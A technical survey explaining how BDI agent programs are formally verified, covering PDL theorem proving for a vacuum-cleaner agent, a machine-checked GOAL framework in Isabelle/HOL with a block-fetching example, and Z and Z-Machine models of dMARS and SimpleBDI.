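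Under interleaved execution, an agent can adopt a new plan while others are unfinished and execute the next step of any adopted plan. AgentSpeak(L) and many of its relatives work this way because it lets an agent attend to something urgent during a long task. However, interleaved plans can interfere with each other. Suppose the vacuum cleaner adopts both cleaning plans in room 1 and evaluates both conditions, leaving `suck` in the first plan and `moveR` and `suck` in the second. If it executes `moveR` first, the `suck` meant for room 1 cleans room 2. The agent then recharges, executes the remaining `suck`, and cleans room 2 again, so room 1 is still dirty after all three plans have finished.

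The expression above cannot describe this run, because in PDL the second action of $r;s$ must start in the state where the first one ended. Here `moveR` ended in a dirty room 2, and the second plan's `suck` started in a clean one, after steps from two other plans. Alechina and colleagues therefore add an interleaving operator, $\parallel$, and define a program as a set of paths instead of pairs. A path may have gaps as long as steps from other plans fill them in the end. If $\hat r$ is the translation of rule $r$ and $\Lambda$ is the set of all rules, the interleaved agent is

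$$\bigcup_{\emptyset \neq \Lambda' \subseteq \Lambda}\ \big\Vert_{r \in \Lambda'}\ \hat{r}^{\,+}$$

In words, the agent selects one or more rules and interleaves repeated runs of them in any order. The new operator adds no expressive power, but the equivalent formula without it can be doubly exponential in size. Ordinary PDL provers do not accept the operator, and Alechina and colleagues ran their example only under non-interleaved execution.

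### The axioms and the result

The prover also has to know what the actions do. One set of axioms states that the agent can execute an action when one of its preconditions holds, and another that it cannot do so otherwise. The remaining axioms for actions describe their effects:

$$\mathit{pre} \land \Phi \Rightarrow [\alpha](\mathit{post} \land \Phi)$$

Here *pre* and *post* are a precondition of the action $\alpha$ and the matching result, and $\Phi$ is any formula that does not mention the atoms the action changes. These are frame axioms, which state what an action leaves alone. Without them, the prover could not rule out that cleaning room 1 makes the agent lose its goal for room 2. For `suck` in room 1, one instance is

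$$Gc_1 \land Gc_2 \land Br_1 \land Bb \Rightarrow [s](Bc_1 \land Gc_2 \land Br_1 \land \neg Bb)$$

The first property to prove is that from its initial state the agent can clean both rooms in three rounds:

$$Gc_1 \land Gc_2 \land Bb \land Br_1 \Rightarrow \langle \mathit{vac}^3\rangle(Bc_1 \land Bc_2)$$

A person can follow the proof easily. In the first round the agent uses the rule for room 1, and after `suck` it believes that room 1 is clean and the battery is empty. Only the charging rule then applies, so the agent moves right and charges. In the third round it uses the rule for room 2, and `suck` achieves the remaining goal. Each step uses an axiom that the action is possible and a frame axiom for its result.

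Alechina and colleagues gave this problem to MSPASS, a prover that handles PDL formulas without iteration. The number of rounds is fixed at three, so the formula needs no iteration operator. Their input was four frame axioms, four axioms about when actions are possible, and the formula with *vac* written out three times. They report that verification was "virtually instantaneous" through the prover's web interface, but give no time in seconds.

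They call this a liveness property, but it means only that the agent *can* succeed. The second property replaces $\langle \mathit{vac}^3\rangle$ with $[\mathit{vac}^3]$, so every completed run of three rounds must leave both rooms clean. It also holds. If the agent starts with room 2 instead, it charges there, returns to room 1 and cleans it in the third round. Alechina and colleagues state that a prover can establish this property too, but they print the input only for the first. The four frame axioms in that input would not be enough for the second property, since none of them describes what happens if the agent begins by moving right.

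Even together, the two properties do not guarantee success. Suppose the agent can never execute `moveL`. If it starts with room 1, it still succeeds, so the first property holds. If it starts with room 2, it gets stuck on the way back and never finishes its third round, so the second property does not cover that case. Both properties therefore hold even though the agent may leave room 1 dirty forever. To exclude this, a verifier would have to prove separately that the agent never gets stuck.

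Another property recalls Rao and Georgeff's axiom of blind commitment:

$$Gc_1 \Rightarrow [\mathit{vac}^+](Bc_1 \lor Gc_1)$$

After any number of rounds, the agent either still has the goal of cleaning room 1 or believes that it has done so. This is a theorem here, and its proof uses the invariant $Bc_1 \lor Gc_1$. MSPASS shows that one round preserves the invariant. It can't handle iteration, so a second prover, PDL-TABLEAU, proves the statement for any number of rounds.

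A person wrote all this input by hand, and it contains mistakes. In the prover input the agent can charge only in room 2, but in the program it can charge anywhere. One axiom for PDL-TABLEAU implies that if the agent believes room 1 is clean and then cleans room 2, it acquires the goal of cleaning room 1. Neither mistake affects the results, because the plans never involve charging in room 1 and either the belief or the goal satisfies the commitment property. But the provers did not detect these mistakes, and a similar one elsewhere could have led to a proof about an agent that behaves differently from the program.

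### How the encoding grows

Generating the axioms automatically would avoid such slips. Alechina and colleagues sketch the simplest way, which is to write a frame axiom for every combination of beliefs and goals. The vacuum cleaner has two possible locations, two battery states, and a possible belief and a possible goal about each room, which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2^4 = 64$ combinations. With four actions, the prover would receive 256 frame axioms instead of the four that a person selected for the first property. A vacuum cleaner with ten rooms would need $10 \times 2 \times 4^{10}$, or about 21 million, frame axioms for each action.

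Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that this more or less turns theorem proving into model checking, because the frame axioms amount to a table of all the transitions. They suggest removing irrelevant parts of the program first, or using more compact frame axioms from work on the situation calculus. They used a prover because PDL provers existed and they knew of no model checker for the logic.

A related article, *Reasoning about agent deliberation* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2010), treats execution strategies more flexibly by using one translation for all of them and putting their differences into the axioms. The translation grows linearly with the program, but the frame axioms can still grow exponentially. The verification problem is decidable, with a triple exponential bound.

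The example shows why the execution strategy matters. An agent is at home in the rain and wants to have breakfast and be at work. Both of its rules require it to be at home, so if it walks to work first, it misses breakfast. This can happen under interleaved execution, under non-interleaved execution, and when the agent alternates between adopting a plan and executing one step of one plan. But if the agent executes one step of *every* current plan after each adoption, it always achieves both goals. If it adopts the plan for work first, it checks for rain in the first cycle, takes the umbrella and eats breakfast in the second, and leaves in the third. This result depends on the umbrella step. Without it, walking to work and eating would fall in the same cycle, and the agent might walk first.

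Automation worked here because the language is propositional. 3APL assumes finite domains, so one can make any 3APL program propositional by replacing each statement that contains variables with all its instances. However, every instance adds atoms, and the number of frame axioms grows exponentially with the number of atoms. Alechina and colleagues expect the method to extend to several agents, but two vacuum cleaners with 64 mental states each have 4,096 joint states. Each could also clean or dirty a room without the other's knowledge, so their beliefs would no longer always be correct.

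In her 2012 talk, Alechina said that theorem proving is a harder problem than model checking but copes more easily with variables and infinite domains. SimpleAPL has neither, so this advantage does not apply to the vacuum cleaner. A model checker could have visited all 64 combinations of its beliefs and goals.

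## Defining and verifying a GOAL agent in Isabelle/HOL

The provers that checked the vacuum cleaner worked from hand-typed axioms, which contained mistakes. With a proof assistant, a verifier can define the agent language, prove once that the rules for reasoning about its programs are correct, and then apply those rules to any agent. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced a suitable language, GOAL, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, together with a pen-and-paper method for proving its programs correct. A journal version followed in 2007. Jensen rebuilt the method in Isabelle/HOL in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022) and used it to verify an agent that fetches a block.

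### Beliefs and goals as formulas

In BDI logics, a goal is a condition that should become true. Earlier agent languages had no such goals. What AgentSpeak(L) called an intention and 3APL called a goal was a structure built from actions. De Boer and colleagues blame this mismatch for the failure to apply BDI logics to programs, and their language GOAL stores goals as formulas. A GOAL agent has no plan library and stores no intentions. At each step, it chooses a single action based on its current beliefs and goals.

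A GOAL agent checks an action's condition when it executes the action, so it never acts on an outdated check. This rules out the bug that let the toy search robot add `can_leave` without grounds.

The agent's state is a pair $\langle\Sigma,\Gamma\rangle$ of a belief base and a goal base, both made up of propositional formulas. Such a pair counts as a mental state if it meets three constraints:

1. The belief base is consistent.
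2. No goal follows from the belief base, since the agent would then believe it had already achieved that goal.
3. Every goal is satisfiable, so the agent never pursues a contradiction.

The last constraint applies to each goal separately. An agent may have both the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema, because it can achieve one after the other.

Conditions on a mental state use two operators:

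$$\begin{aligned}
\langle\Sigma,\Gamma\rangle \models B\varphi \quad&\text{if and only if}\quad \Sigma \models \varphi\\
\langle\Sigma,\Gamma\rangle \models G\varphi \quad&\text{if and only if}\quad \Sigma \not\models \varphi \ \text{ and some } \gamma\in\Gamma \text{ entails } \varphi
\end{aligned}$$

Believing $\varphi$ now means that $\varphi$ follows from the belief base, whether or not it is stored there. Unlike the toy robot, a GOAL agent can therefore believe "`found` or `area_empty`" without believing either half. This definition brings back logical omniscience, but in propositional logic a program can at least compute what follows.

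The definition of $G$ also counts subgoals as goals. De Boer and colleagues give the example of an agent that shops for books online and starts with a single goal, to have bought both Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Michael Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason*. This conjunction entails each of its halves, so having bought Dennett's book is also a goal until the agent believes it has bought it. The conjunction stays in the goal base until the agent believes both halves at the same time. Two separate goals do not combine into a joint goal.

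Originally, the subgoals were members of the goal base, which made every non-empty goal base infinite, because a formula has infinitely many consequences. *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (Jensen, 2021) moved the subgoals into the meaning of $G$, as above, to allow finite goal bases.

This changes the language slightly. If the shopping agent drops the goal of buying Dennett's book, it still has the goal of buying Bratman's book under the original definition, but in the Isabelle version it deletes the whole conjunction and has no goal left. However, the Isabelle version works better when the agent gives up a belief. If the agent stops believing that it has bought Dennett's book, buying it becomes a goal again. The original constraints also require this, but the original rule for updating goals after such an action can only remove goals, so the result is not a proper mental state.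 Neither difference affects the block-fetching agent, whose only goal is a single symbol that it never drops.

### Actions and runs

A GOAL agent can execute actions that the programmer defines, and it can adopt or drop goals.

| Action | When it is possible | New belief base | New goal base |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer's action $a$ | $\mathcal{T}$ has a value for $a$ in this state | the value of $\mathcal{T}$ | $\Gamma$ without the goals the agent now believes |
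| adopt $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is satisfiable and the agent does not believe it | unchanged | $\Gamma$ with $\varphi$ added |
| drop $\varphi$ | always | unchanged | $\Gamma$ without the goals that entail $\varphi$ |

The belief-update function $\mathcal{T}$ takes an action and a state and returns the new belief base, or no value if the agent cannot execute the action in that state. By default the agent is blindly committed to its goals, but the programmer can override this with a drop action.

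The program is a set $\Pi$ of conditional actions, written $\chi \rhd \mathit{do}(a)$, where $\chi$ is a condition on beliefs and goals. For example, the shopping agent may search for a book if it believes it is on the bookshop's main page, does not believe that the book is in its cart, and has the goal of having bought the book. The belief conditions serve as a precondition for the action, and the goal condition states its purpose.

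Jensen assumes that only the agent can change its mental state. Every change then results from one of the agent's own actions, which have fixed outcomes, so a proof has to consider only the actions in $\Pi$. This assumption excludes sensor reports.

A trace is an infinite run of the agent, $M_0, b_0, M_1, b_1, M_2, \dots$, in which mental states alternate with conditional actions. At each step the scheduler picks an action. If the action is enabled, meaning that its condition is true and the agent can execute it, the agent does so. Otherwise the mental state stays the same.

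A trace is fair if every action in $\Pi$ is scheduled infinitely often. The meaning of a GOAL agent is the set of its fair traces from the initial mental state. Without fairness, a verifier could prove almost nothing about progress, because the scheduler could keep picking an action that is not enabled, and the agent's mental state would never change.

GOAL's interpreter does not guarantee fairness. Jensen explains in *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (2021) that by default it selects the first applicable rule in the program. If the first rule always applies, the later ones are never selected. Safety proofs that assume fairness still hold, since any finite prefix of an unfair run is also a prefix of some fair run, but proofs of progress may not hold unless only one action is ever enabled at a time.

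### Formulas as data

To prove theorems about GOAL, one has to represent its formulas inside Isabelle, which already has a logic of its own. In a shallow embedding, GOAL's "and" would simply be Isabelle's "and". Jensen uses a deep embedding, in which formulas are data. With simplified names, the definition of a propositional formula looks like this:

```
datatype form = Prop nat | Neg form | Imp form form
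              | Dis form form | Con form form
```

A formula is a tree with numbered symbols at its leaves. A separate recursive function gives the tree a meaning. If `f` assigns truth values to the symbols, `Prop x` is true when `f x` is true, `Neg p` is true when `p` is not, and so on. In the 2022 version, mental-state formulas are trees of the same kind with statements about beliefs and goals at the leaves. Traces are infinite, so they need a codatatype instead.

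With a deep embedding, one can prove facts about all formulas, or about everything a set of proof rules can derive. Jensen defines a small proof system for mental states, with axioms such as $B\varphi \Rightarrow \neg G\varphi$, and proves it sound, meaning that every formula it derives is true in every mental state. This took about 80 lines in an early version, according to Jensen and colleagues. Jensen did not prove the converse, completeness, for the underlying propositional calculus, so the rules may fail to derive some true formulas, but this does not affect soundness.

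Deep embedding also makes some work harder. Isabelle's automatic tools handle Isabelle's own connectives well, but they treat an embedded formula as just another data structure. The three constraints on mental states also add work, because Isabelle's simple types cannot easily express them. They are stated in a separate definition that theorems have to assume, and the verifier has to prove that changes to a mental state preserve the constraints.

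Machine checking helps prevent even small errors. The printed text of Jensen's paper contains a stray negation that reverses the claim that equivalent formulas are equivalent goals. The Isabelle lemma later in the paper states the claim correctly, since Isabelle would not have accepted a proof of the printed version.

### Claims about a single action

A Hoare triple $\{\varphi\}\,a\,\{\psi\}$ means that if $\varphi$ is true when the agent attempts action $a$, then $\psi$ is true afterwards. If $a$ is not enabled, the attempt leaves the mental state unchanged, and $\psi$ must be true in that state.

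This definition closes the loophole in the vacuum cleaner's guarantees, where an action could satisfy a claim just because the agent could not execute it. For example, $\{B\,\mathit{at\_block}\}\ \mathit{pick\_up}\ \{B\,\mathit{holding}\}$ is false if, in some mental state, the agent believes it is next to a block, does not believe it is holding one, and cannot execute the action.

The verifier describes each of the programmer's actions by a list of triples, some of them effect axioms, which state what the action changes, and the rest frame axioms. Jensen's proof system then derives further triples with 17 rules, of which ten concern only adopt and drop. The block-fetching agent needs these:

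| Rule | What it derives |
|---|---|
| Import | any triple in the agent's specification |
| Infeasible action | $\{\varphi\}\,a\,\{\varphi\}$, if $\varphi$ implies that $a$ is not enabled |
| Persistence | $\{G\varphi\}\,a\,\{B\varphi \lor G\varphi\}$, if $a$ is not a drop action |
| Conjunction | $\{\varphi_1\land\varphi_2\}\,a\,\{\psi_1\land\psi_2\}$ from $\{\varphi_1\}\,a\,\{\psi_1\}$ and $\{\varphi_2\}\,a\,\{\psi_2\}$ |
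| Consequence | a triple with a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition |
| Conditional action | $\{\varphi\}\ \chi\rhd \mathit{do}(a)\ \{\psi\}$ from $\{\varphi\land\chi\}\,a\,\{\psi\}$, if $\varphi\land\neg\chi$ implies $\psi$ |

The persistence rule is the commitment property that Alechina and colleagues proved for a single goal of a vacuum cleaner agent. It holds for every GOAL agent because the language defines how goals change.

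Jensen's soundness theorem states that every triple these rules derive is true. The proof goes through the rules one by one, and most cases follow from the definitions. The import rule is an exception because it lets the verifier use triples written by a person, which may be false.

### Specifications that no agent could meet

The verifier writes only triples and never has to write down $\mathcal{T}$. It is therefore possible to write triples that no belief-update function satisfies. Take an action that moves a robot from a drop zone to a room, with the effect

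$$\{B\,\mathit{dropzone}\}\ \mathit{go\_room}\ \{B\,\mathit{room} \land \neg B\,\mathit{dropzone}\}$$

and imagine that the verifier carelessly adds the frame axiom $\{B\,\mathit{dropzone}\}\ \mathit{go\_room}\ \{B\,\mathit{dropzone}\}$. By the conjunction rule, after the move the robot both believes and does not believe that it is in the drop zone. A contradiction implies everything, so the consequence rule gives $\{B\,\mathit{dropzone}\}\ \mathit{go\_room}\ \{B\,\mathit{collect}\}$. The robot has "collected" the block by setting off to look for it.

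For this reason a verifier first has to show that the specification is satisfiable. Jensen's definition has two parts, which must hold for every action in every proper mental state:

- If the action's condition is true, some consistent new belief base satisfies the postcondition of every triple whose precondition was true.
- If the condition is false, every triple whose precondition is true already has a true postcondition.

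Because of the second part, the effect axioms in the example below repeat each action's full condition. The shorter triple $\{\mathit{true}\}\ \mathit{pick\_up}\ \{B\,\mathit{holding}\}$ would fail because a robot with no block within reach cannot execute the action, so its beliefs do not change.

Jensen proves that every satisfiable specification has a $\mathcal{T}$ that complies with it. For a single action, the proof builds $\mathcal{T}$ state by state from the belief bases that the first part guarantees. Each entry in the specification concerns a different action, so the functions built for the entries don't overlap and can be combined into one. For a particular agent, the verifier can then define $\mathcal{T}$ as "some function that complies with the specification", which relies on the axiom of choice. Isabelle would accept this definition even if no such function existed, but then nobody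 could prove anything useful about $\mathcal{T}$. The framework therefore requires a proof that one exists before its theorems can be used for that agent.

### From single actions to whole runs

Claims about whole runs need temporal operators, and GOAL's come largely from UNITY, a language for parallel programs that Lawrence Paulson had already formalised in Isabelle. The simplest is "unless". The formula $\varphi\ \mathsf{unless}\ \psi$ means that once $\varphi$ is true it stays true until $\psi$ becomes true, or forever if $\psi$ never does. Jensen proves that this holds in every fair trace exactly when every conditional action $b$ in $\Pi$ satisfies

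$$\{\varphi\land\neg\psi\}\ b\ \{\varphi\lor\psi\}$$

A claim about infinitely long runs thus reduces to a finite list of claims about single steps. If $\psi$ is "false", the triples mean that every action preserves $\varphi$, as in the invariant proof for the toy search robot.

For progress there is "ensures". The formula $\varphi\ \mathsf{ensures}\ \psi$ adds to "unless" that $\psi$ does eventually become true. To prove it, the verifier needs the triples above and one helpful action $b^*$ in $\Pi$ with

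$$\{\varphi\land\neg\psi\}\ b^*\ \{\psi\}$$

Suppose $\varphi$ is true and $\psi$ is not. The first set of triples ensures that $\varphi$ stays true as long as $\psi$ is false. Fairness guarantees that $b^*$ is eventually scheduled. When it is, either $\psi$ has already become true, or $\varphi\land\neg\psi$ still holds and $b^*$ makes $\psi$ true. The argument does not bound how long this takes.

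Not every kind of progress fits this pattern, because the helpful action must work in every state where $\varphi$ is true and $\psi$ is not. For example, a robot might keep turning its head from left to right and be able to pick up a block only while looking left. A fair scheduler could select the pick-up action infinitely often, but only while the robot looks right. The robot would then never pick up the block, although it repeatedly could have.

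"Leads to", written $\mapsto$, joins several "ensures" steps. If $\varphi\ \mathsf{ensures}\ \psi$, then $\varphi\mapsto\psi$. If $\varphi\mapsto\chi$ and $\chi\mapsto\psi$, then $\varphi\mapsto\psi$. If several conditions each lead to $\psi$, so does their disjunction, which is useful when an agent can reach its goal in different ways. Jensen proves that if $\varphi\mapsto\psi$, then whenever $\varphi$ is true in a fair trace, $\psi$ is true then or later.

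### The block-fetching agent

The example comes from Blocks World for Teams, a simulated environment in which agents collect coloured blocks from rooms and deliver them in a given order. Jensen reduces the task to one agent and one block. The agent starts in the drop zone, where it must later deliver the block. It believes `dropzone`, not `room`, not `holding` and not `at_block`, and its only goal is `collect`. (These names are slightly shorter than Jensen's.) It has five actions.

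| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `go_room` | $B\,\mathit{dropzone} \land \neg B\,\mathit{holding}$ | $B\,\mathit{room}$ |
| `go_block` | $B\,\mathit{room} \land \neg B\,\mathit{at\_block} \land \neg B\,\mathit{holding}$ | $B\,\mathit{at\_block}$ |
| `pick_up` | $B\,\mathit{at\_block} \land \neg B\,\mathit{holding}$ | $B\,\mathit{holding}$ |
| `go_dropzone` | $B\,\mathit{room} \land B\,\mathit{holding}$ | $B\,\mathit{dropzone}$ |
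| `put_down` | $B\,\mathit{holding} \land B\,\mathit{dropzone}$ | $B\,\mathit{collect}$ |

The theorem is that the starting situation leads to the belief that the agent has collected the block:

$$B\,\mathit{dropzone} \land \neg B\,\mathit{at\_block} \land \neg B\,\mathit{holding} \land G\,\mathit{collect} \ \mapsto\ B\,\mathit{collect}$$

Jensen splits the proof into five links, and a single action accomplishes each one.

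| Link | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $B\,\mathit{dropzone}$, $\neg B\,\mathit{at\_block}$, $\neg B\,\mathit{holding}$, $G\,\mathit{collect}$ | $B\,\mathit{room}$, $\neg B\,\mathit{at\_block}$, $\neg B\,\mathit{holding}$, $G\,\mathit{collect}$ | `go_room` |
| 2 | the same | $B\,\mathit{room}$, $B\,\mathit{at\_block}$, $\neg B\,\mathit{holding}$, $G\,\mathit{collect}$ | `go_block` |
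| 3 | the same | $B\,\mathit{room}$, $B\,\mathit{holding}$, $G\,\mathit{collect}$ | `pick_up` |
| 4 | the same | $B\,\mathit{dropzone}$, $B\,\mathit{holding}$, $G\,\mathit{collect}$ | `go_dropzone` |
| 5 | the same | $B\,\mathit{collect}$ | `put_down` |

("The same" means the condition that the previous link reached.) Only one action is enabled at each stage, so there are no alternative routes to consider. This also means that the interpreter can always take the first applicable rule without causing problems for this agent.

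### One link by hand

Jensen's printed paper omits the frame axioms and the details of the links, but the first link is short enough to reconstruct. Its starting condition $\varphi$ and the condition it reaches, $\psi$, differ only in that $\varphi$ contains $B\,\mathit{dropzone}$ where $\psi$ contains $B\,\mathit{room}$. Proving the link requires showing that every action satisfies $\{\varphi\land\neg\psi\}\,b\,\{\varphi\lor\psi\}$ and that `go_room` satisfies $\{\varphi\land\neg\psi\}\,b\,\{\psi\}$.

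None of the other four actions is enabled, so by the rule for infeasible actions they all leave $\varphi$ true. `go_dropzone` and `put_down` require the agent to believe `holding`, and `pick_up` requires it to believe `at_block`, but $\varphi$ excludes both beliefs. `go_block` requires the agent to believe `room`. Since $\varphi$ contains the rest of $\psi$, this belief would make $\psi$ true, which contradicts the $\neg\psi$ in the precondition.

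`go_room` is enabled, because $\varphi$ contains both parts of its condition. Its effect axiom gives $B\,\mathit{room}$, but $\psi$ has three more parts, and the effect axiom says nothing about them. Three frame axioms fill the gap:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\{\neg B\,\mathit{at\_block}\}\ \mathit{go\_room}\ \{\neg B\,\mathit{at\_block}\}\\
&\{\neg B\,\mathit{holding}\}\ \mathit{go\_room}\ \{\neg B\,\mathit{holding}\}\\
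&\{\neg B\,\mathit{collect}\}\ \mathit{go\_room}\ \{\neg B\,\mathit{collect}\}
\end{aligned}$$

The first two match parts of $\psi$ directly. The third helps show that the agent keeps its goal. By the persistence rule, after the action the agent either still has the goal `collect` or believes it has achieved it. Before the action it had the goal, so by the axiom $B\varphi\Rightarrow\neg G\varphi$ it did not believe `collect`. By the frame axiom, it still does not believe `collect` after the action, so $G\,\mathit{collect}$ must hold. The conjunction rule then combines all four parts of $\psi$, and the rule for conditional actions completes the link.

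These triples for `go_room` are also satisfiable, because whenever the action is enabled, the belief base that contains only `room` meets the effect axiom and all three frame axioms. An agent that updated its beliefs this way would lose all its other beliefs, but the first link would still hold, because the proof uses only the triples and so covers every $\mathcal{T}$ that complies with them.

Later links also need an invariant that the agent never believes it is in two places at once. In the third link, the agent is next to the block and has to pick it up. If it still believed it was in the drop zone, `go_room` would also be enabled, and nothing guarantees that it would still believe it was next to the block after moving away. The effect axioms in the table do not remove old locations, so the invariant must depend on the unprinted part of the specification. Jensen states this invariant explicitly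 in the 2021 pen-and-paper proof, where the effect of moving to a new place includes no longer being in the old one.

With five actions and five links, the chain requires 25 Hoare triples, one for each action in each link. The verification also requires the frame axioms, the invariants and the satisfiability proof.

### From program code to specification

An ordinary GOAL program does not contain Hoare triples, so they have to be extracted. Jensen shows how to do this for an agent in the Blocks World simulator. The action `goTo` has an empty postcondition in the program because GOAL programmers prefer the agent to learn the effects of its actions through perception. A separate module holds the rules for perception. If the agent perceives that it is in a room and does not yet believe it, the module adds the belief, and it deletes the belief when the agent no longer perceives this.

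The logic has no percepts. Jensen's solution is to label these rules with the name of the action that causes the percept and then treat them as effects of that action. For the move from the drop zone `r0` to the room `r1`, the result is

$$\{B(\mathit{in}(r_0)\land\neg\mathit{in}(r_1))\}\ \mathit{goTo}(r_1)\ \{B(\mathit{in}(r_1)\land\neg\mathit{in}(r_0))\}$$

The action's condition comes from the program's decision rules. The simulator hides the blocks until the agent enters a room, so Jensen writes the block's location into the initial beliefs. The translation assumes a single agent that knows everything relevant at the start, and actions that take no time and have one possible outcome. A person still has to do the translation, because only someone who knows the environment can tell which percepts belong to which action.

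The machine-checked proof begins after the code has been translated into triples. Jensen did not formalise this translation in Isabelle, so an error in it would go unnoticed, and the agent he verified there is a heavily simplified version of the program. Jensen and colleagues objected that the work on CASL stayed at the level of specifications. The same objection applies to their own line of work, though less strongly, because Isabelle now contains the semantics of the core of a language in which people write agents, and there is a recipe for translating the code into triples.

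The simplification also removed the most agent-like part of the program, the dependence of its actions on goals. In the 2021 version, `goTo` requires the agent to have the goal of collecting a red block, but none of the five conditions in the Isabelle version includes a goal. The proof would still reach $B\,\mathit{collect}$ if one deleted $G\,\mathit{collect}$ from every link, along with the frame axiom that preserves it. The example therefore tests the framework's treatment of beliefs but hardly tests its treatment of goals.

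### Size and effort

The framework is about 2,400 lines of Isabelle, and the block-fetching agent another 1,100. On a modern laptop the framework loads in a few seconds and the example in about a minute, which Jensen expects to shorten with some optimisation. He admits that proofs about an agent "can become quite tedious" to do by hand, and that Isabelle's automation needs further work to suit them.

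The 1,100 lines are the more worrying figure because a verifier writes the framework once, but every new agent needs its own specification, satisfiability proof and chain of links. Jensen's agent has five actions and passes through six situations in a fixed order, which a person can check on paper in a few minutes. Nobody has reported using this framework to verify an agent with fifty actions and real choices, so we don't know how the effort would grow.

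The logic is also propositional, so a building with 20 rooms needs a separate symbol for the agent being in each room, and each symbol needs its own frame axioms. Jensen concedes that in this form the method is "in many ways similar to model-checking" and hopes that richer logics will give proof an advantage. The framework handles only one agent. An extension for agents that communicate exists on paper but is not part of the Isabelle version. The framework's general theorems are a stronger reason to use proof. They establish that the rules are sound and that "unless" and "ensures" reduce to single actions for every GOAL agent that fits the framework's assumptions, which checking individual programs could not do.

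The theorem for the block-fetching agent ends in $B\,\mathit{collect}$, a belief. Its last step uses the effect axiom for `put_down`, which says that the agent comes to believe `collect` whenever it puts a block down while believing that it is in the drop zone. The theorem would still be true if the block had slipped out of the gripper on the way there.

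## Modelling richer agents with Z-Machines and Event-B

The GOAL agent that Jensen verified in Isabelle/HOL has no plan library, so it never has to choose between plans, suspend one for a subgoal or recover when one fails. Abstract state machines can model agents that do these things. The variables of such a machine make up the agent's state, and each of its operations has a precondition and an update. As in the proof for the toy search robot, an invariant has to hold at the start and every operation has to preserve it, but a tool now works out what must be proved for each operation.

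### The Z specification of dMARS

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) dates from 1987 and was probably the best-established agent architecture of the 1990s. Engineers applied it to fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and to air-traffic management. Rao simplified its C++ successor, dMARS, to get AgentSpeak(L). By 1998 several other systems were said to follow the PRS model but differed from it in important ways, and nobody had defined the model exactly. *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues, 1998) did so in Z, a specification language that uses set theory and first-order logic to describe a system's states and the operations that change them.

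The changing part of a dMARS agent's state consists of its beliefs, its intentions and a queue of events. Besides the usual trigger, condition and body, a plan has a maintenance condition that must stay true while the plan runs and two lists of belief updates, one for success and one for failure. The body is a tree in which each branch carries an action or a subgoal, and the agent completes the plan by reaching any leaf from the root. An intention is a stack of partly executed plans with the current one on top.

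If the event queue is not empty, the agent takes an event from it and selects a matching plan. A plan for a subgoal goes on top of the intention that generated the subgoal, while a plan for an external event starts a new intention. If the queue is empty, the agent picks an intention and tries one branch of its top plan. When a branch fails, the agent deletes it and can try another. When no branches are left, the plan fails, and the agent records this so that it will not retry that plan instance for that subgoal.

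This specification covers much more of a working BDI system than SimpleAPL or GOAL does, but d'Inverno and colleagues proved no theorems about it. They intended it as a guide for implementers and a benchmark for comparing architectures, and left a proof theory to future work. They did run a type checker, which catches mistakes such as using a plan where the specification needs a belief.

A type checker misses many errors, though. When a plan fails, the agent has to fill in the variables in its list of failure updates and then perform the updates. The printed operation computes the filled-in list, `groundfailacts`, but then performs `failacts`, the original list with the variables still in it. Both lists have the same type, so the checker accepts the operation. An attempt to prove that the belief base never contains a variable would have failed at this operation. Similarly, none of the printed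 operations checks the maintenance condition.

### SimpleBDI

*Formal Verification of BDI Agents* (Wright, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) uses the state-machine approach in Isabelle/HOL, where one file can hold both a specification and its proofs. It models SimpleBDI, a language that Dennis and Oren originally designed to help people find out why an agent did something (*Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, 2022).

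A SimpleBDI program is a set of plans with an order of preference. Each plan has a guard (a list of beliefs that must be present or absent), some belief updates and at most one action. In Dennis and Oren's example, a Mars rover has to drive to a site and drill. One of its plans applies if the rover believes that it is at the start, that the terrain is safe and that it has the goal of reaching the site. The plan starts the drive to a waypoint and replaces the belief `at_start` with `at_waypoint`.

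The language does not support separate goals, sequences of actions within a plan or multiple intentions. Dennis and Oren argue that programmers can reproduce all three with extra beliefs and suitable priorities, although the programs get longer and harder to read. The rover's plan, for instance, represents its goal as a belief called `goal_at_location`.

### The reasoning cycle as a Z-Machine

Wright and colleagues used Z-Machines, a Z-style modelling notation that runs inside Isabelle/HOL. A Z-Machine consists of a state, its invariants, an initial state and a set of operations. *Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B* (Xu, Rivière and colleagues, 2026) describes the SimpleBDI model as a typed record of beliefs, goals and plans, with an operation for each step of the reasoning cycle.

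Dennis and Oren's cycle has three stages, which translate into operations roughly as follows. (The table follows their rules, and Wright and colleagues' operations may differ in detail.)

| Operation | Precondition | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive($V$) | the stage is "perceive" and $V$ does not contradict itself | apply the sensor updates $V$ to the beliefs; go to "select" |
| Select($\pi$) | the stage is "select", the guard of $\pi$ is true, and no plan with a true guard is preferred to $\pi$ | store $\pi$ as the current plan; go to "execute" |
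| Execute | the stage is "execute" | apply the current plan's belief updates; record its action; go to "perceive" |

An empty plan with the lowest priority is always available, so the agent can select something even if no other guard is true.

Updates in a Z-Machine have to be deterministic, but SimpleBDI picks at random between equally preferred plans. Making the plan a parameter of Select solves this, because a proof about Select must then hold for every plan that meets the precondition. The sensor updates are a parameter for the same reason. Including them improves on SimpleAPL and the GOAL framework, where only the agent's own actions could change its beliefs.

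Let $s$ be a state, $I$ an invariant, and $\mathit{op}$ an operation with parameter $x$. The verifier has to prove that $I$ is true in the initial state and that, for each operation,

$$I(s) \land \mathit{pre}_{\mathit{op}}(x, s) \Rightarrow I(\mathit{update}_{\mathit{op}}(x, s))$$

The right-hand side is $I$ with each variable replaced by its new value. This is an ordinary formula about sets, numbers and records, with no temporal operators or infinite runs. Isabelle's simplifier can often finish the proof, and if not, `sledgehammer` passes the formula to external provers. *Automated Compositional Verification for RoboChart State Machines* (2023) uses the same division for models of robot software, where a verifier can check each transition separately against the invariants.

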